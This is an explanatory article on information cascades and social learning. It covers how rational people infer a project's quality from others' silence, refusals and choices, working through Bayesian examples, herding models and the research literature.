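# Information cascades and what can be inferred when others have not yet decided

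## How can another person's silence be evidence?

People who face the same choice often make it one after another. Patients on a waiting list accept or refuse the same donor kidney, employers read the same CV, and investors hear the same pitch. Each can see something of what earlier people did, but rarely why. Economists use the term social learning when people revise their beliefs after watching or talking to others. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) dates most of the formal theory of social learning to the early 1990s. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee published one model of people choosing in sequence, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another. In both models, fully rational people can reach a point where each makes the same choice regardless of her own evidence. This run of identical choices is called an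 information cascade, and everyone in it may be wrong.

A person can learn from others' inaction as well as from their actions. Suppose a buyer visits a house that has been on the market for seven months. She likes it, her surveyor found no fault, and the price looks fair, but the delay may still be evidence about the house's quality. *Time-on-the-market as a sign of quality* (Taylor, 1999) models what buyers can infer from such a delay and how a seller should set the price when buyers reason this way. A seller may start with an excessively high price so that a slow sale gives later buyers less reason to doubt the house. A research summary on the grants database Grantome lists three explanations the buyer should consider: she may be the first to have found the house, earlier visitors may have thought it overpriced for their tastes, or they may have spotted a flaw that she missed. Only the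 last is bad news for her. How buyers in real markets treat such houses is an empirical question.

### States, signals and odds

This section uses "project" to mean the house, job candidate or investment being considered. The state is the unknown fact that determines the right choice, which here is whether the project is good or bad. A private signal is evidence about the state that only one person sees, such as her own surveyor's opinion. The signal's accuracy, p, is the probability that it points to the true state. If p = 0.7, the signal looks good 70% of the time when the project is good and 30% of the time when the project is bad.

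The simplest models also assume conditional independence, which means that once the state is fixed, one person's signal gives no information about another's. Two surveyors who visit the same house will tend to agree, since they are looking at the same roof. But if the roof is rotten and one surveyor misses it, the other is no more likely to miss it. The assumption would fail if both had learned from the same bad textbook.

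Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief, and its odds form is the easiest to use here. For any observation e:

P(good | e) / P(bad | e) = P(good) / P(bad) × P(e | good) / P(e | bad)

The left side is the odds on a good project after the observation. The right side is the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observation if the project is good, divided by its probability if the project is bad. The odds rise if the ratio is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. A good signal of accuracy 0.7 has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so a buyer who began at even odds now puts the probability of a good project at 0.7. A bad signal of the same accuracy has the inverse ratio. If the signals are conditionally independent, she can multiply their ratios, so one good signal and one bad signal cancel out.

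Silence, meaning the observation that others have not acted, goes into the same formula as any other evidence. It counts against a project exactly when it is more likely if the project is bad than if the project is good. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, build on earlier work by Harris, Corner and Hahn and conclude that, in general, missing evidence should change a belief when the chance of its being missing depends on whether the hypothesis is true. Bertrand Russell's teapot is an example where that chance does not depend on the hypothesis. Nobody has seen a china teapot orbiting the Sun, but if the teapot is too small for any telescope, nobody would have seen it even if it were there. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the lack of sightings provides no evidence. Logic textbooks have long classed inferences from missing evidence as fallacies, under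 the name "arguments from ignorance". Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, think the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

How weak silence is as evidence against a project depends mostly on how often good projects are also met with silence. The likelihood ratio of silence is its probability given a good project divided by its probability given a bad one. The denominator is at most 1, so the ratio can never be lower than the numerator. If only one good house in ten sells within seven months, then seven months without a sale has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.9, and is weak evidence that the house is bad, however discerning the buyers are.

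### Why nobody has acted

When nobody has acted on an opportunity, such as a house for sale, the others may have looked at it and turned it down for good. They may never have had the chance to act, because the listing was obscure or they were not looking for a house that year. Or they may be waiting and could still act.

How much the buyer should change her odds that the house is good depends greatly on which explanation is true. If she knew that a particular person had looked and declined because of a bad signal of accuracy 0.7, she should multiply her odds by 3/7. If she knew that he had never heard of the house, she should leave them unchanged. Waiting is harder to interpret. Someone who thinks the house is hopeless has little reason to keep the option open, so waiting might even be a mildly good sign, but people who wait in order to watch one another need a separate analysis. The reason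 for declining also matters, since a visitor who left because he wanted a bigger garden gives her very little evidence about the roof.

She usually observes only that the house is unsold, so she has to work out how probable that is under each state, taking all the explanations together.

### Three silent people

Suppose three other people each have a private signal of accuracy 0.7. There is a probability q that each has had the chance to act, regardless of the state. Anyone who gets the chance immediately acts if his signal is good or declines if it is bad. They decide independently, without seeing one another, and the buyer would know if any of them had acted.

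When the project is good, a given person acts with probability 0.7q: he must have had the chance and also drawn a good signal. He therefore stays silent with probability 1 − 0.7q. When the project is bad, he acts only on a misleading signal, so he stays silent with probability 1 − 0.3q. For three people the likelihood ratio of silence is

((1 − 0.7q) / (1 − 0.3q))³

The buyer starts from even odds and has a good signal of her own, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3. Multiplying the two ratios gives her new odds, which the last column shows as a probability.

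| Chance q that each person could have acted | Likelihood ratio of the silence | Probability of a good project, given her own good signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

If all three certainly had the chance, their silence amounts to three bad signals against her one good one, and she should think the project probably bad despite her own surveyor's report. If each had only an even chance, the same silence nearly cancels her signal. The two balance when q, the probability that each had the chance, is about 0.52. So her decision depends on q, which has nothing to do with the house itself and which she may know very poorly.

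The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the three people's chances of seeing the house were independent. Suppose there is a probability of one half that the estate agent never advertised it, and that otherwise all three people saw it. Each person still had an even chance of seeing it, but the probability that all three are silent is now 0.51 for a good project and 0.67 for a bad one, a ratio of 0.76. Her final probability that the project is good is then 0.64 instead of 0.51, exactly what it would be after the silence of one person with an even chance. When a single cause could have kept everyone away, additional silent people soon add little evidence.

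### "I would have heard about it by now"

Philosophers have studied a question closely related to where a value for q should come from. *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (Goldberg 2011) and the earlier book *Relying on Others* (Goldberg 2010) examine beliefs that people hold because no report to the contrary has reached them. For example, a person who has heard nothing about a new world war concludes that there isn't one. *Spreading the Credit* (Palermos 2015) sets out five conditions that Goldberg considers jointly sufficient for such a belief to be reliable enough for knowledge. The conditions are that some source tends to report on matters of this kind, that it reliably uncovers and publicises the truths in that domain, that it has had enough time to do so, that the person has encountered no report, and that a report would have reached her if there had been one.

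The buyer's version of the thought is "if this were a good house, someone would have bought it by now", and similar conditions apply. There must be people who look for houses like this one, can recognise a good one, would buy it and have had time to do so, and she must be someone who would notice the purchase. Together, these conditions make silence unlikely if the house is good. In the example, the probability that at least one of the three would have acted on a good project is 0.97 when q = 1 and 0.73 when q = 0.5.

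Coverage in this sense determines only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, however. Newspapers seldom report wars that have not happened, so the denominator, the probability of silence when the claim is false, is close to 1 and may be overlooked. But buyers sometimes buy bad houses. In the example at q = 1, at least one of three people would act on a bad project with probability 0.66, so the ratio is 0.08 rather than the 0.03 it would be if nobody ever acted on a bad project. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, come closer to what the buyer needs. Their principle requires that, for a high proportion of claims, a person has evidence for the claim from her source if and only if the claim is true, and the "only if" part rules out false alarms.

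Coverage can also fail without the person noticing. Bayruns García gives an invented example in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*. Jim, a white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit, hears a colleague say that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no legitimate reason. He dismisses the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. The claim is true, and he has not heard about it because of racial injustice in his society. Jim treats the paper's silence as very unlikely if the claim is true, when it was likely either way. Goldberg does require a person to be sensitive to whether the conditions for coverage hold before her belief counts as justified. Palermos objects that this makes justification depend again on the individual's own skill at setting expectations, which is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's aim of showing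 that such justification is partly social. On either view, the buyer has to estimate q from her own sense of the market, and that estimate can be badly wrong even if she reasons correctly from it.

In conversation, people often take silence as agreement. Goldberg has argued that a listener may presume that someone who stays silent does not reject what was just said, unless something defeats that presumption. Klieber (2024) disputes this view in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*. The rule about likelihood ratios applies here too. Silence in a market counts against quality because the visible act is buying, but in conversation the visible act is objecting, so silence counts in favour of the claim. Both inferences require that people were free to buy or object. Lackey (2018) argues in *Silence and Objecting* that the standard account of conversational silence is an idealisation that leaves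 out the actual situation of systematically marginalised people. Someone who cannot safely object is about equally likely to stay silent whether or not they agree.

Historians face the same difficulty when a past author doesn't mention an event. *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, by Milstead, uses the philosopher Timothy McGrew's method of splitting the expected report into three steps. The author would have noticed the event, would have recorded it, and the record would have survived. Starting from even odds, if each step has probability 0.9, the silence raises the probability that the event never happened to 0.79. If each has probability 0.67, the silence raises it to less than 0.6. Milstead also examines a Victorian argument based on the historian Eusebius's silence about what an earlier bishop, Papias, had written. That argument requires six steps, and if each has probability 0.6,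 the silence is almost no evidence. Similarly, when a buyer relies on a friend not having heard of any offers, the friend adds another step at which the news could have been lost.

Another mistake is to consider one kind of missing evidence and overlook others. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that, under fairly mild conditions, failing to find a good argument for a claim lowers its probability. They concede that the theorem also applies to the claim's negation, so a person who has found no good argument on either side must count both absences. The buyer has heard of no offers, but if she would also have heard of failed surveys, she must count the absence of that news too.

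### When a source declines to answer

The silent people so far have only failed to act, but a buyer can often question someone directly. Suppose she asks the estate agent whether the cellar floods, and he starts talking about the garden. Young and colleagues model this situation with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for how each depends on the others. If the source, here the agent, is an expert, he believes the truth about the hypothesis; otherwise he has no belief about it. What he says depends on his belief, which answer he wants people to accept, how strongly he cares about that, and how much accuracy matters in the setting. An unbiased source says what he believes. A strongly biased source whose belief conflicts with his wishes lies if accuracy matters little and says nothing if it matters a lot.

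Silence is then a sign that a person cannot honestly say what he would like to. The agent would like to say that the cellar is dry. If he is knowledgeable and would suffer for lying, his change of subject suggests that it floods. In a numerical example, four things each have a probability of 0.8: he is strongly biased, his bias is towards "dry", he is an expert, and accuracy matters. In the model's tables, silence is then about half as likely when the cellar is dry as when it floods, so the probability of "dry" falls from 0.5 to 0.32. If the chance that he is an expert is only 0.2, the probability falls only to 0.47, because he probably just doesn't know. The chance of expertise affects the inference here much as q did in the example of the three silent people.

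People's judgements partly fit this pattern. In one study, 325 British participants read about a politician who ignored a question about the effects of a tax reform. The researchers varied his seniority, the wording of the question, and whether he faced it in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. Using starting beliefs from a separate group of 49 people, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in average answers across the eight conditions. The fit is close, but it covers only eight averages and does not show that any individual reasons this way.

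The results of the other study, with 185 participants, only partly matched the model. In the scenario, a man named Keith said nothing when asked whether a colleague had committed some workplace offence. When Keith was the colleague's friend, participants responded as the model predicted. When Keith was his enemy, the model predicted that his silence would suggest innocence most strongly if he worked with the man every day and was asked in an official enquiry. Participants instead drew the stronger inference when he hardly knew the man, and when the question came at a party. Young and colleagues suspect that participants also considered loyalty, since even an enemy may hesitate to get a colleague into trouble, but they have not yet found a way to add loyalty to the model that reproduces the answers.

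## When is it rational to act against your own evidence?

The three silent people in the earlier example made up their minds separately, so each silence was a separate piece of evidence. People in a queue can often see what those ahead of them chose, and then their choices are no longer independent. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) analyse a very simple case in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A project is equally likely to be good or bad. Acting costs 1/2 and returns 1 if the project is good and nothing if it is bad, so acting is worthwhile only when the project is more likely to be good than bad. Each person has one private signal of accuracy p, and the signals are independent given the project's quality. People choose once, in a fixed order, and each sees every earlier choice but not the signal behind it. Anyone who is indifferent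 tosses a fair coin.

### The first three people

Call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol, and let p = 0.7. Ann has only her own signal, so she acts if it is good and declines if it is bad. Everyone after her can infer her signal from her choice.

Suppose Ann acts. If Bob's signal is also good, he has two good signals and acts. If his signal is bad, it cancels Ann's, and he tosses the coin. So if Bob declines, everyone knows that his signal was bad, but if he acts, he may have had a good signal, or he may have had a bad one and acted because of the toss.

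Carol sees that both Ann and Bob acted, and she can work out how strong the evidence from each act is. Ann's act is equivalent to one good signal, with a likelihood ratio of 2.33. Bob's is weaker evidence, because he may have had a bad signal and followed Ann on a coin toss. He follows her with probability 0.85 if the project is good and 0.65 if it is bad, a ratio of 1.31. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 3.05, so the social belief, the probability that the project is good given only what everyone can see, is 0.75. A good signal of her own raises Carol's probability to 0.88, and a bad one lowers it to 0.57. Both are above one half, so she acts whatever her signal.

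With a bad signal, Carol acts against her private evidence but in line with her evidence as a whole. She ignores her own information, as people often put it, only in the sense that it doesn't change her choice. She is barely persuaded with a bad signal and would be fairly confident with a good one, so she would accept different bets on the project in the two cases. But because she can only act or decline, and acts either way, nobody behind her can tell which signal she had.

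The fourth person therefore learns nothing from Carol's choice. She would have made the same choice with either signal, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the social belief stays at 0.75. He faces the same problem she did and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. An information cascade has started, and it never ends unless new evidence comes in from outside.

If Ann and Bob both decline, the same reasoning produces a down cascade with a social belief of 0.25. The house buyer with a good signal put the probability of a good house at 0.16 when three people had each looked at the house and declined independently. If they had instead decided in turn, each seeing the earlier decisions, she would learn nothing from the third refusal and only a little from the second. Her probability would then be 0.43, so she should still decline, but it would be a close call.

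### How often a cascade is right

When acts and refusals are equal in number and the next two people choose differently, their signals must have been opposite. The social belief returns to one half, and the next person is in Ann's position. People can therefore ignore such pairs and track only the lead, the difference between the number of acts and refusals. With no lead, a person follows her signal. With a lead of one, she follows her signal if it agrees with the lead and tosses a coin if it doesn't. With a lead of two, she goes with the lead whatever her signal, and a cascade begins.

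This rule gives the probability that a cascade is correct. Suppose the project is good, and take people two at a time, starting from a level position:

- Both act with probability p(1 + p)/2.
- Both decline with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2.
- They split with probability p(1 − p), and the next pair starts again from level.

Only the first two outcomes end the process, so the chance of ending in the correct cascade is the first probability divided by the sum of the first two:

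P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

At p = 0.7 the three probabilities are 0.595, 0.195 and 0.21, and the chance that a cascade is correct is 0.595/0.79, or about 0.75. Carol's social belief is the same, because a rational person in a cascade knows how often such cascades are right.

Cascades start quickly. With p = 0.7, a cascade has begun after two people 79% of the time, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is about 1 in 2,400. On average, two or three people choose before the cascade starts, so the outcome depends heavily on who chooses first. If the first four signals are good, good, bad, bad, everyone acts, but if the same signals arrive as bad, bad, good, good, everyone declines.

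### What the queue loses

If people could see one another's signals as well as their choices, then at p = 0.7 the majority of the first 25 signals would be right about 98% of the time, and the chance of error would shrink towards zero as the queue grew. When only choices are visible, the millionth person is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if she had decided on her own. Watching everyone before her has given her about 5 of the 30 percentage points she could have gained, or 18%. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that this share rises from zero for very noisy signals to one half for very accurate ones, so people in this model always get less than half of the possible gain.

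The ceiling of one half comes from the coin toss. When signals are almost perfect, nearly every wrong cascade starts with a misleading signal for Ann. Bob's signal is almost certainly right, but it only cancels hers, so he tosses the coin and joins her half the time. Half of her mistakes therefore become permanent. *Rational and Naive Herding* (Eyster and Rabin, 2009) describes a version in which an indifferent person follows her own signal. A cascade then requires a lead of two actual signals, and it is correct with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). The table compares the two rules.

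| Accuracy p of one signal | Correct cascade, coin toss | Share of possible gain | Correct cascade, own signal breaks ties | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 8% | 0.69 | 23% |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 18% | 0.84 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 29% | 0.94 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 40% | 0.99 | 88% |

So "less than half" holds under only one of the two tie-breaking rules. Under both, learning stops after a handful of people, and the chance of a wrong cascade never falls to zero however long the queue.

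Economists call the cause an information externality. An externality is an effect on other people that the person choosing has no reason to take into account. Carol's choice is best for her, but those behind her learn nothing from it, and their mistakes don't affect her. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with two neighbouring restaurants. A hundred diners know that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each also has a private signal, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner's signal for B cancels the first diner's signal for A, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A, as does everyone after her. Following her own signal would have lowered her chance of a better dinner by only two percentage points. The third diner would then have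 known about her signal and chosen B, and the rest would have followed.

Better information at the front of the queue can make the loss worse. If Ann's accuracy is 0.71 and everyone else's is 0.70, Bob no longer faces a tie when his signal disagrees with hers, so he follows her. Everyone after him does the same, and the whole queue is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. If Ann were slightly less accurate than the others, Bob would follow his own signal and everyone from Carol onwards would do better. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a practical response in their survey. According to the Talmud, judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not simply follow senior ones.

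### Banerjee's model

In Banerjee's formal model, unlike his restaurant example, people choose from a continuum of options, the numbers from 0 to 1. Exactly one option pays, and even those close to it pay nothing. Each person has a signal with probability α, and a signal is correct with probability β. A false signal is equally likely to point to any option. Later people see which options earlier people chose, but not whether they had signals.

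The first person follows her signal if she has one. If she has none, she picks 0 by convention, so the others know that she had no signal. A second person without a signal copies the first. If he has a different signal from hers, he has no reason to prefer either, and Banerjee assumes that he follows his own. Suppose that the first two people chose the same option, other than 0, and the third has a signal for a different one. The first person's signal is as likely to be right as the third's. But the second person's agreement makes the first two people's choice more likely to be right, because he either had no signal or had the same signal as the first, and two people can share a signal only if it is correct. So the third person ignores her own signal and chooses the same option as the first two.

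The probability that nobody ever finds the right option, however large the population, is

(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

Nobody finds the right option if the first signal is wrong and someone without a signal then chooses before anyone with a correct one. When α and β are both 0.5, this happens one time in three. When β is very small, it happens almost always. If people chose without watching one another, someone in a large population would almost certainly find the right option.

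In this model, hiding the early choices can therefore help the group. If the first n people cannot see one another's choices, those with signals act on them, and any two of them who agree must be right. Everyone later can safely copy that pair. If n is chosen well and the population is large enough, nearly everyone ends up at the right option. Banerjee also finds that a larger reward for being first to the right option, as in academic research, makes people rely on their own signals for longer. But if enough people have already joined one option, a latecomer may still give up the chance of that reward and follow them.

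### How strong can one signal be?

In the binary model, no single signal can outweigh a lead of two. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch prove more generally that, with any finite number of possible signal values and under mild conditions, the probability that a cascade eventually starts approaches one. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, show that a herd, a run of identical choices, can settle on the wrong option if and only if private signals are bounded in strength.

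Signals are bounded if the probability that a person would give to a good project from her own signal alone always stays some fixed distance away from 0 and 1. They are unbounded if this probability can come arbitrarily close to both, even if very rarely. With bounded signals, there is a largest likelihood ratio that one signal can have, say 3. Once the odds from earlier choices exceed 3 to 1, nobody's signal can reverse them, so the social belief can never reach certainty. With unbounded signals, someone may still arrive with evidence strong enough to make her leave the herd, however long it is. When nobody leaves, that is evidence that the herd is right, and people end up making the right choice with probability one.

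Smith and Sørensen's encyclopaedia entry *Observational Learning* gives an example where private probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so signals are unbounded. If the project's gains and losses are equal in size, a single refusal brings the social belief down to one third or lower, even after a million people have acted. This happens because everyone knows that only a person with overwhelming private evidence would have refused. Smith and Sørensen concede that this may sound unrealistic, since it requires everyone to trust that a lone dissenter is rational. If a fraction of people choose at random, one contrary choice has a less drastic effect, but people still learn.

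Bounded signals can also lead to a wrong herd without a cascade. In a second example from the same entry, private probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and gains and losses are equal. The social belief approaches 1/3 or 2/3 but never reaches either, so a sufficiently strong signal would always change the next person's choice. But the chance of such a signal falls so quickly that, from some point on, everyone makes the same choice. Smith and Sørensen call this a limit cascade. Here a good project ends in a herd of refusals one time in three, while a person acting alone would wrongly decline it about 42% of the time.

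The two groups of researchers disagree about how important cascades in the strict sense are. *Observational Learning* describes them as the rare outcome. With most standard continuous signal distributions, such as the normal or the uniform, a queue that doesn't start in a cascade never enters one. The paper considers the finite signals in the 1992 model a convenient but misleading case. Bikhchandani and colleagues reply in their survey that much real evidence takes only a few values, such as a friend's "yeah" when asked whether a film is worth seeing. They add that no data could distinguish a world in which extremely strong signals are extremely rare from one in which they don't exist. They seem to be right on the practical question, because even when people are certain to learn the truth eventually, the expected wait for a correct herd can be infinite, so a person deciding today may be no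 better off than in a true cascade.

### More ways to choose

Carol could not pass on her signal because she had only two options. If she could choose how much to invest, and every change in her belief changed the amount, later people could read her belief from her choice. Ali (2018), in *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds*, credits this result to a 1993 paper by In Ho Lee. In Lee's setting, people choose a number between 0 and 1 and lose the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the state is high and 0 if it is low. Each person's best choice is then the probability they give to the high state. Because each choice reveals the person's belief, the queue learns the truth even from weak signals.

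Ali shows that a continuum of options is not enough to prevent a cascade. The important property is responsiveness, which means that any change in belief changes the best choice. Suppose people may choose any number from 0.1 to 1. They still have a continuum of options, but everyone whose probability is below 0.1 chooses 0.1. If signals are bounded, the queue can get stuck at 0.1, just as it can get stuck with two options. Many real choices have such a minimum. An investor can vary how much she invests, but she can't invest less than nothing, so mild doubters and firm sceptics both invest nothing and others can't tell them apart. Banerjee's model isn't responsive either, because a near miss earns nothing, so people have no reason to adjust their choice slightly when their beliefs change slightly.

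Adding a few options can even make long-run choices less accurate. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues use the same squared loss and signals of accuracy 0.7, and assume that indifferent people follow their signals. When only 0 and 1 are available, the first person follows her signal, at an expected loss of 0.3. If she can also choose 1/2, she does so whatever her signal, because that lowers her expected loss to 0.25. Others learn nothing from her choice, so they all choose 1/2 too. The typical long-run error (the square root of the average squared loss) rises from about 0.39 to 0.5. With five evenly spaced options, the error falls below 0.2. But if signals have an accuracy of only 0.51, going from 3 options to 49 doesn't reduce the error.

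### Is herding irrational?

In these models, when a hundred people all follow the first two, each of them does better by joining. With a bad signal in the middle of a cascade, Carol is right 57% of the time if she joins and 43% of the time if she follows her signal. A person who sees others' choices can always disregard them and do what she would have done alone, so if she uses them correctly, she cannot do worse on average. As Eyster and Rabin put it, rational herding is inefficient compared with pooling everyone's information, but not compared with what people could achieve in isolation. Some individuals lose by joining a wrong cascade, but they could not have known this in advance.

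Rational people in a herd are also not overconfident. If herds of a certain kind are wrong 40% of the time, their members are on average no more than 60% confident. People are more plausibly irrational when they are sure of a choice because so many others have made it. Eyster and Rabin model naive observers who take each earlier choice to reflect only that person's private signal. With p = 0.7, such an observer who sees ten people in a row act puts the probability of a good project at 99.98%, when the correct figure in the coin-toss model is 75%.

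The error compounds because the people they watch have also been watching others. Where choices fully reveal beliefs, the third person counts the first person's signal twice, once directly and once through the second person's choice, and the fourth person counts it four times. In simulations of a setting where rational people always learn the truth, naive people became fully confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time. If each person instead chooses repeatedly and receives a new signal each time, she would eventually learn the truth alone, but may never learn it if she naively watches others. Watching others is therefore guaranteed to do no harm on average only if people read others' choices correctly, which people in experiments do only imperfectly.

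Interpreting other people's choices correctly can also lead someone to the opposite conclusion. Suppose three people choose at once, and their choices reveal how strong their evidence is. Each shows one unit of evidence in favour of a project, on a scale where independent evidence adds up. Three more people see these choices, so they start with three units in favour. If each of them shows only one unit in favour, each must have had private evidence worth two units against. The total is three units for and six against, so a rational newcomer who sees all six people mildly in favour should conclude that the project is probably bad.

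### When people see only recent choices

In the cases so far, everyone has known the whole history and their own place in it. A diner who sees five people at a table, or an investor whose last few contacts all bought the same asset, doesn't know how long the run has lasted. Antić and Pei (2026), in *Informative Imitation*, study people in this position and find that imitation can make a herd better evidence.

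In this model, each person sees how many of the last m people acted. A fraction of people know for certain whether the project is good or bad, and the rest have no private signal. People with low costs gain from acting in either case, while people with high costs gain only if the project is good and need evidence before they will act. Nobody can see another person's cost or whether that person was informed. In equilibrium, uninformed people with high costs act only if all of the last m people did, and "herd" here means such an unbroken run.

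The paper's main theorem is that, when m is at least 2, the likelihood ratio of a herd rises with the probability that these uninformed people join it. The table applies the formula to a case where 20% of people are informed and half have high costs.

| Number m of recent choices visible | Likelihood ratio of a herd if the uninformed with high costs never join | Likelihood ratio if they always join |
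| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 7.20 |

In the last row, if uninformed people with high costs never join, five people in a row mostly act because they happen to have low costs, and such runs are fairly rare whether the project is good or bad. If uninformed people with high costs always join and the project is good, nobody has a reason to break a run once it has formed, so every newcomer sees a herd. If the project is bad, an informed person with high costs eventually arrives and declines, and newcomers see a herd only about 14% of the time. Imitation lengthens runs, and a long run has probably included more informed people. If the project were bad, any of them with high costs would have ended the run.

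Whether to join can then depend on what others do. Suppose an uninformed person with high costs needs a likelihood ratio of at least 4 before acting. With m = 5, she should join if others like her do and stay out if they don't, so both patterns can be equilibria. Antić and Pei prove that, when several equilibria exist, the one with the most imitation leaves no type of person worse off and usually benefits uninformed people with high costs.

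This is consistent with the 1992 results. Carol's imitation did harm because it hid her signal, but the imitators in this model have no signals to hide. When they decline, they interrupt runs for reasons unrelated to the state. The finding reverses in some cases where people learn that the option exists only by being informed or by seeing a recent act. After a gap, only an informed person can start a new run, so a restart is strong evidence. Imitation makes these gaps rarer. If most people have low costs and few are informed, this effect dominates and imitation makes herds less informative.

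Antić and Pei also consider informed people whose signals are slightly unreliable. The main result still holds as long as people with high costs don't need very strong evidence before acting. If they do, a person who sees that none of the last m people acted may decline to act despite having a good signal. More imitation elsewhere can strengthen her reason to decline, because it can make the fact that nobody acted recently stronger evidence that the project is bad.

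## What should you infer when you can see only those who acted?

When Carol saw Ann and Bob decline, she knew that two people had looked at the project and turned it down. A house buyer rarely knows how many people have looked at a house and turned it down, because only sales are public. *Biased social learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2013) gives the example of a journal referee, who leans towards rejecting a paper if he learns that another journal has rejected it. Usually he can only guess whether the paper was submitted elsewhere before.

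The three silent people in the house example also left no trace, but they decided without seeing one another. If visitors can see earlier acts, how good a signal each one needs before acting depends on what she saw. A later visitor then has to estimate both how many people came and how good a signal each of them needed. Her conclusion should depend heavily on whether she knows how long the project has been available.

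### Arrivals that nobody sees

In Herrera and Hörner's model, acting costs c and returns 1 if the project is good and nothing if it is bad, so a person should act if she thinks the probability of a good project is at least c. People arrive at random moments, at an average rate of λ per unit of time whether the project is good or bad. Each has a private signal x between 0 and 1, with higher values more favourable. When she arrives, she sees the dates of all earlier acts and immediately acts or declines. Nobody sees refusals or arrivals, but everyone knows the current date and λ.

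Let F1(x) be the probability that a signal falls below x when the project is good, and F0(x) the same probability when it is bad. Low signals are more common for bad projects, so F0(x) is the larger of the two. Let l(x) be the likelihood ratio of the signal x, and L the social belief written as odds. A person is exactly indifferent when

l(x) × L = c / (1 − c)

The signal that solves this equation is the threshold. People with higher signals act, and people with lower ones decline. If the social belief falls, the threshold rises.

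Now take a very short interval, dt, in which nobody acts. The probability that someone arrives is λdt. If the project is good, she acts with probability 1 − F1(x), where x is the threshold, so the probability of silence is 1 − λ(1 − F1(x))dt. If it is bad, the probability of silence is 1 − λ(1 − F0(x))dt. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio just below 1, and the logarithm of the odds on a good project therefore falls at the rate

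λ(F0(x) − F1(x))

This is the arrival rate multiplied by the share of visitors who would decline a bad project minus the share who would decline a good one. A visitor learns nothing from silence if nobody is arriving, or if the threshold is so high that nobody would act on either kind of project. Each further week of silence eventually matters less than the one before, because the social belief has already fallen and few people would now act even on a good project.

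When somebody acts, the social belief jumps. Her signal must have been above the threshold, so everyone multiplies the odds by (1 − F1(x)) / (1 − F0(x)). This ratio grows with the threshold, which means an act after a long silence is stronger evidence than an act on the first day.

### A solved example

Herrera and Hörner solve the model exactly for one family of signals. In its simplest version, λ = 1, the cost and the initial belief are both 1/2, and

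F1(x) = (eˣ − 1) / (e − 1) and F0(x) = (e − e¹⁻ˣ) / (e − 1)

The likelihood ratio of a signal then ranges from 0.37 to 2.72, so the best possible signal would raise a person's probability from 0.5 to only 0.73. On average, one visitor arrives per unit of time. The table is for a project on which nobody has yet acted.

| Time without an act | Threshold | Social belief | Chance that a visitor would act if the project is good | Chance if it is bad | Social belief just after a first act |
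| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62% | 38% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 50% | 27% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 38% | 18% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 12% | 5% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.50 |

The social belief drops by 0.11 in the first two units of time and by only 0.03 between the fifth and the tenth. It approaches 0.27 but never reaches it, because at 0.27 the best possible signal would bring a person back to exactly even odds. A single act at time 5 reverses the whole decline, raising the belief from 0.30 to 0.52. The person who acted did so despite knowing about the silence, so her signal must have been very good.

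The chance that nobody ever acts is 14% for a good project and 39% for a bad one. These outcomes are limit cascades in Smith and Sørensen's sense, because some possible signal would have persuaded each visitor to act.

### Does hiding refusals do harm?

People are certain to learn the truth eventually if and only if signals are unbounded, the same condition as when everyone can see refusals. In Herrera and Hörner's second example, the likelihood ratio of a signal is x/(1 − x), which has no upper limit. The number of acts is then certain to grow forever if the project is good, but is finite if the project is bad. Nobody acts on a bad project 61% of the time.

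Learning from silence alone is slow. If nobody acts, the solution implies that the social belief in the project falls from 50% to 10% in the time about 7 visitors take to arrive, to 1% after about 54, and to 0.1% after about 500. Herrera and Hörner point out that people can infer unseen refusals from the absence of acts only if everyone knows the arrival rate and refusing is the only hidden choice.

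With bounded signals, hiding refusals can make universal inaction either more or less likely than in the 1992 setting, where each refusal is visible. Herrera and Hörner, who make this comparison, mostly study whether anyone ever acts, which suits a house or a patent because only one person can have it. In that case, nobody gains by postponing her decision if others don't postpone theirs, because while she waits, either nothing happens or someone else takes the item.

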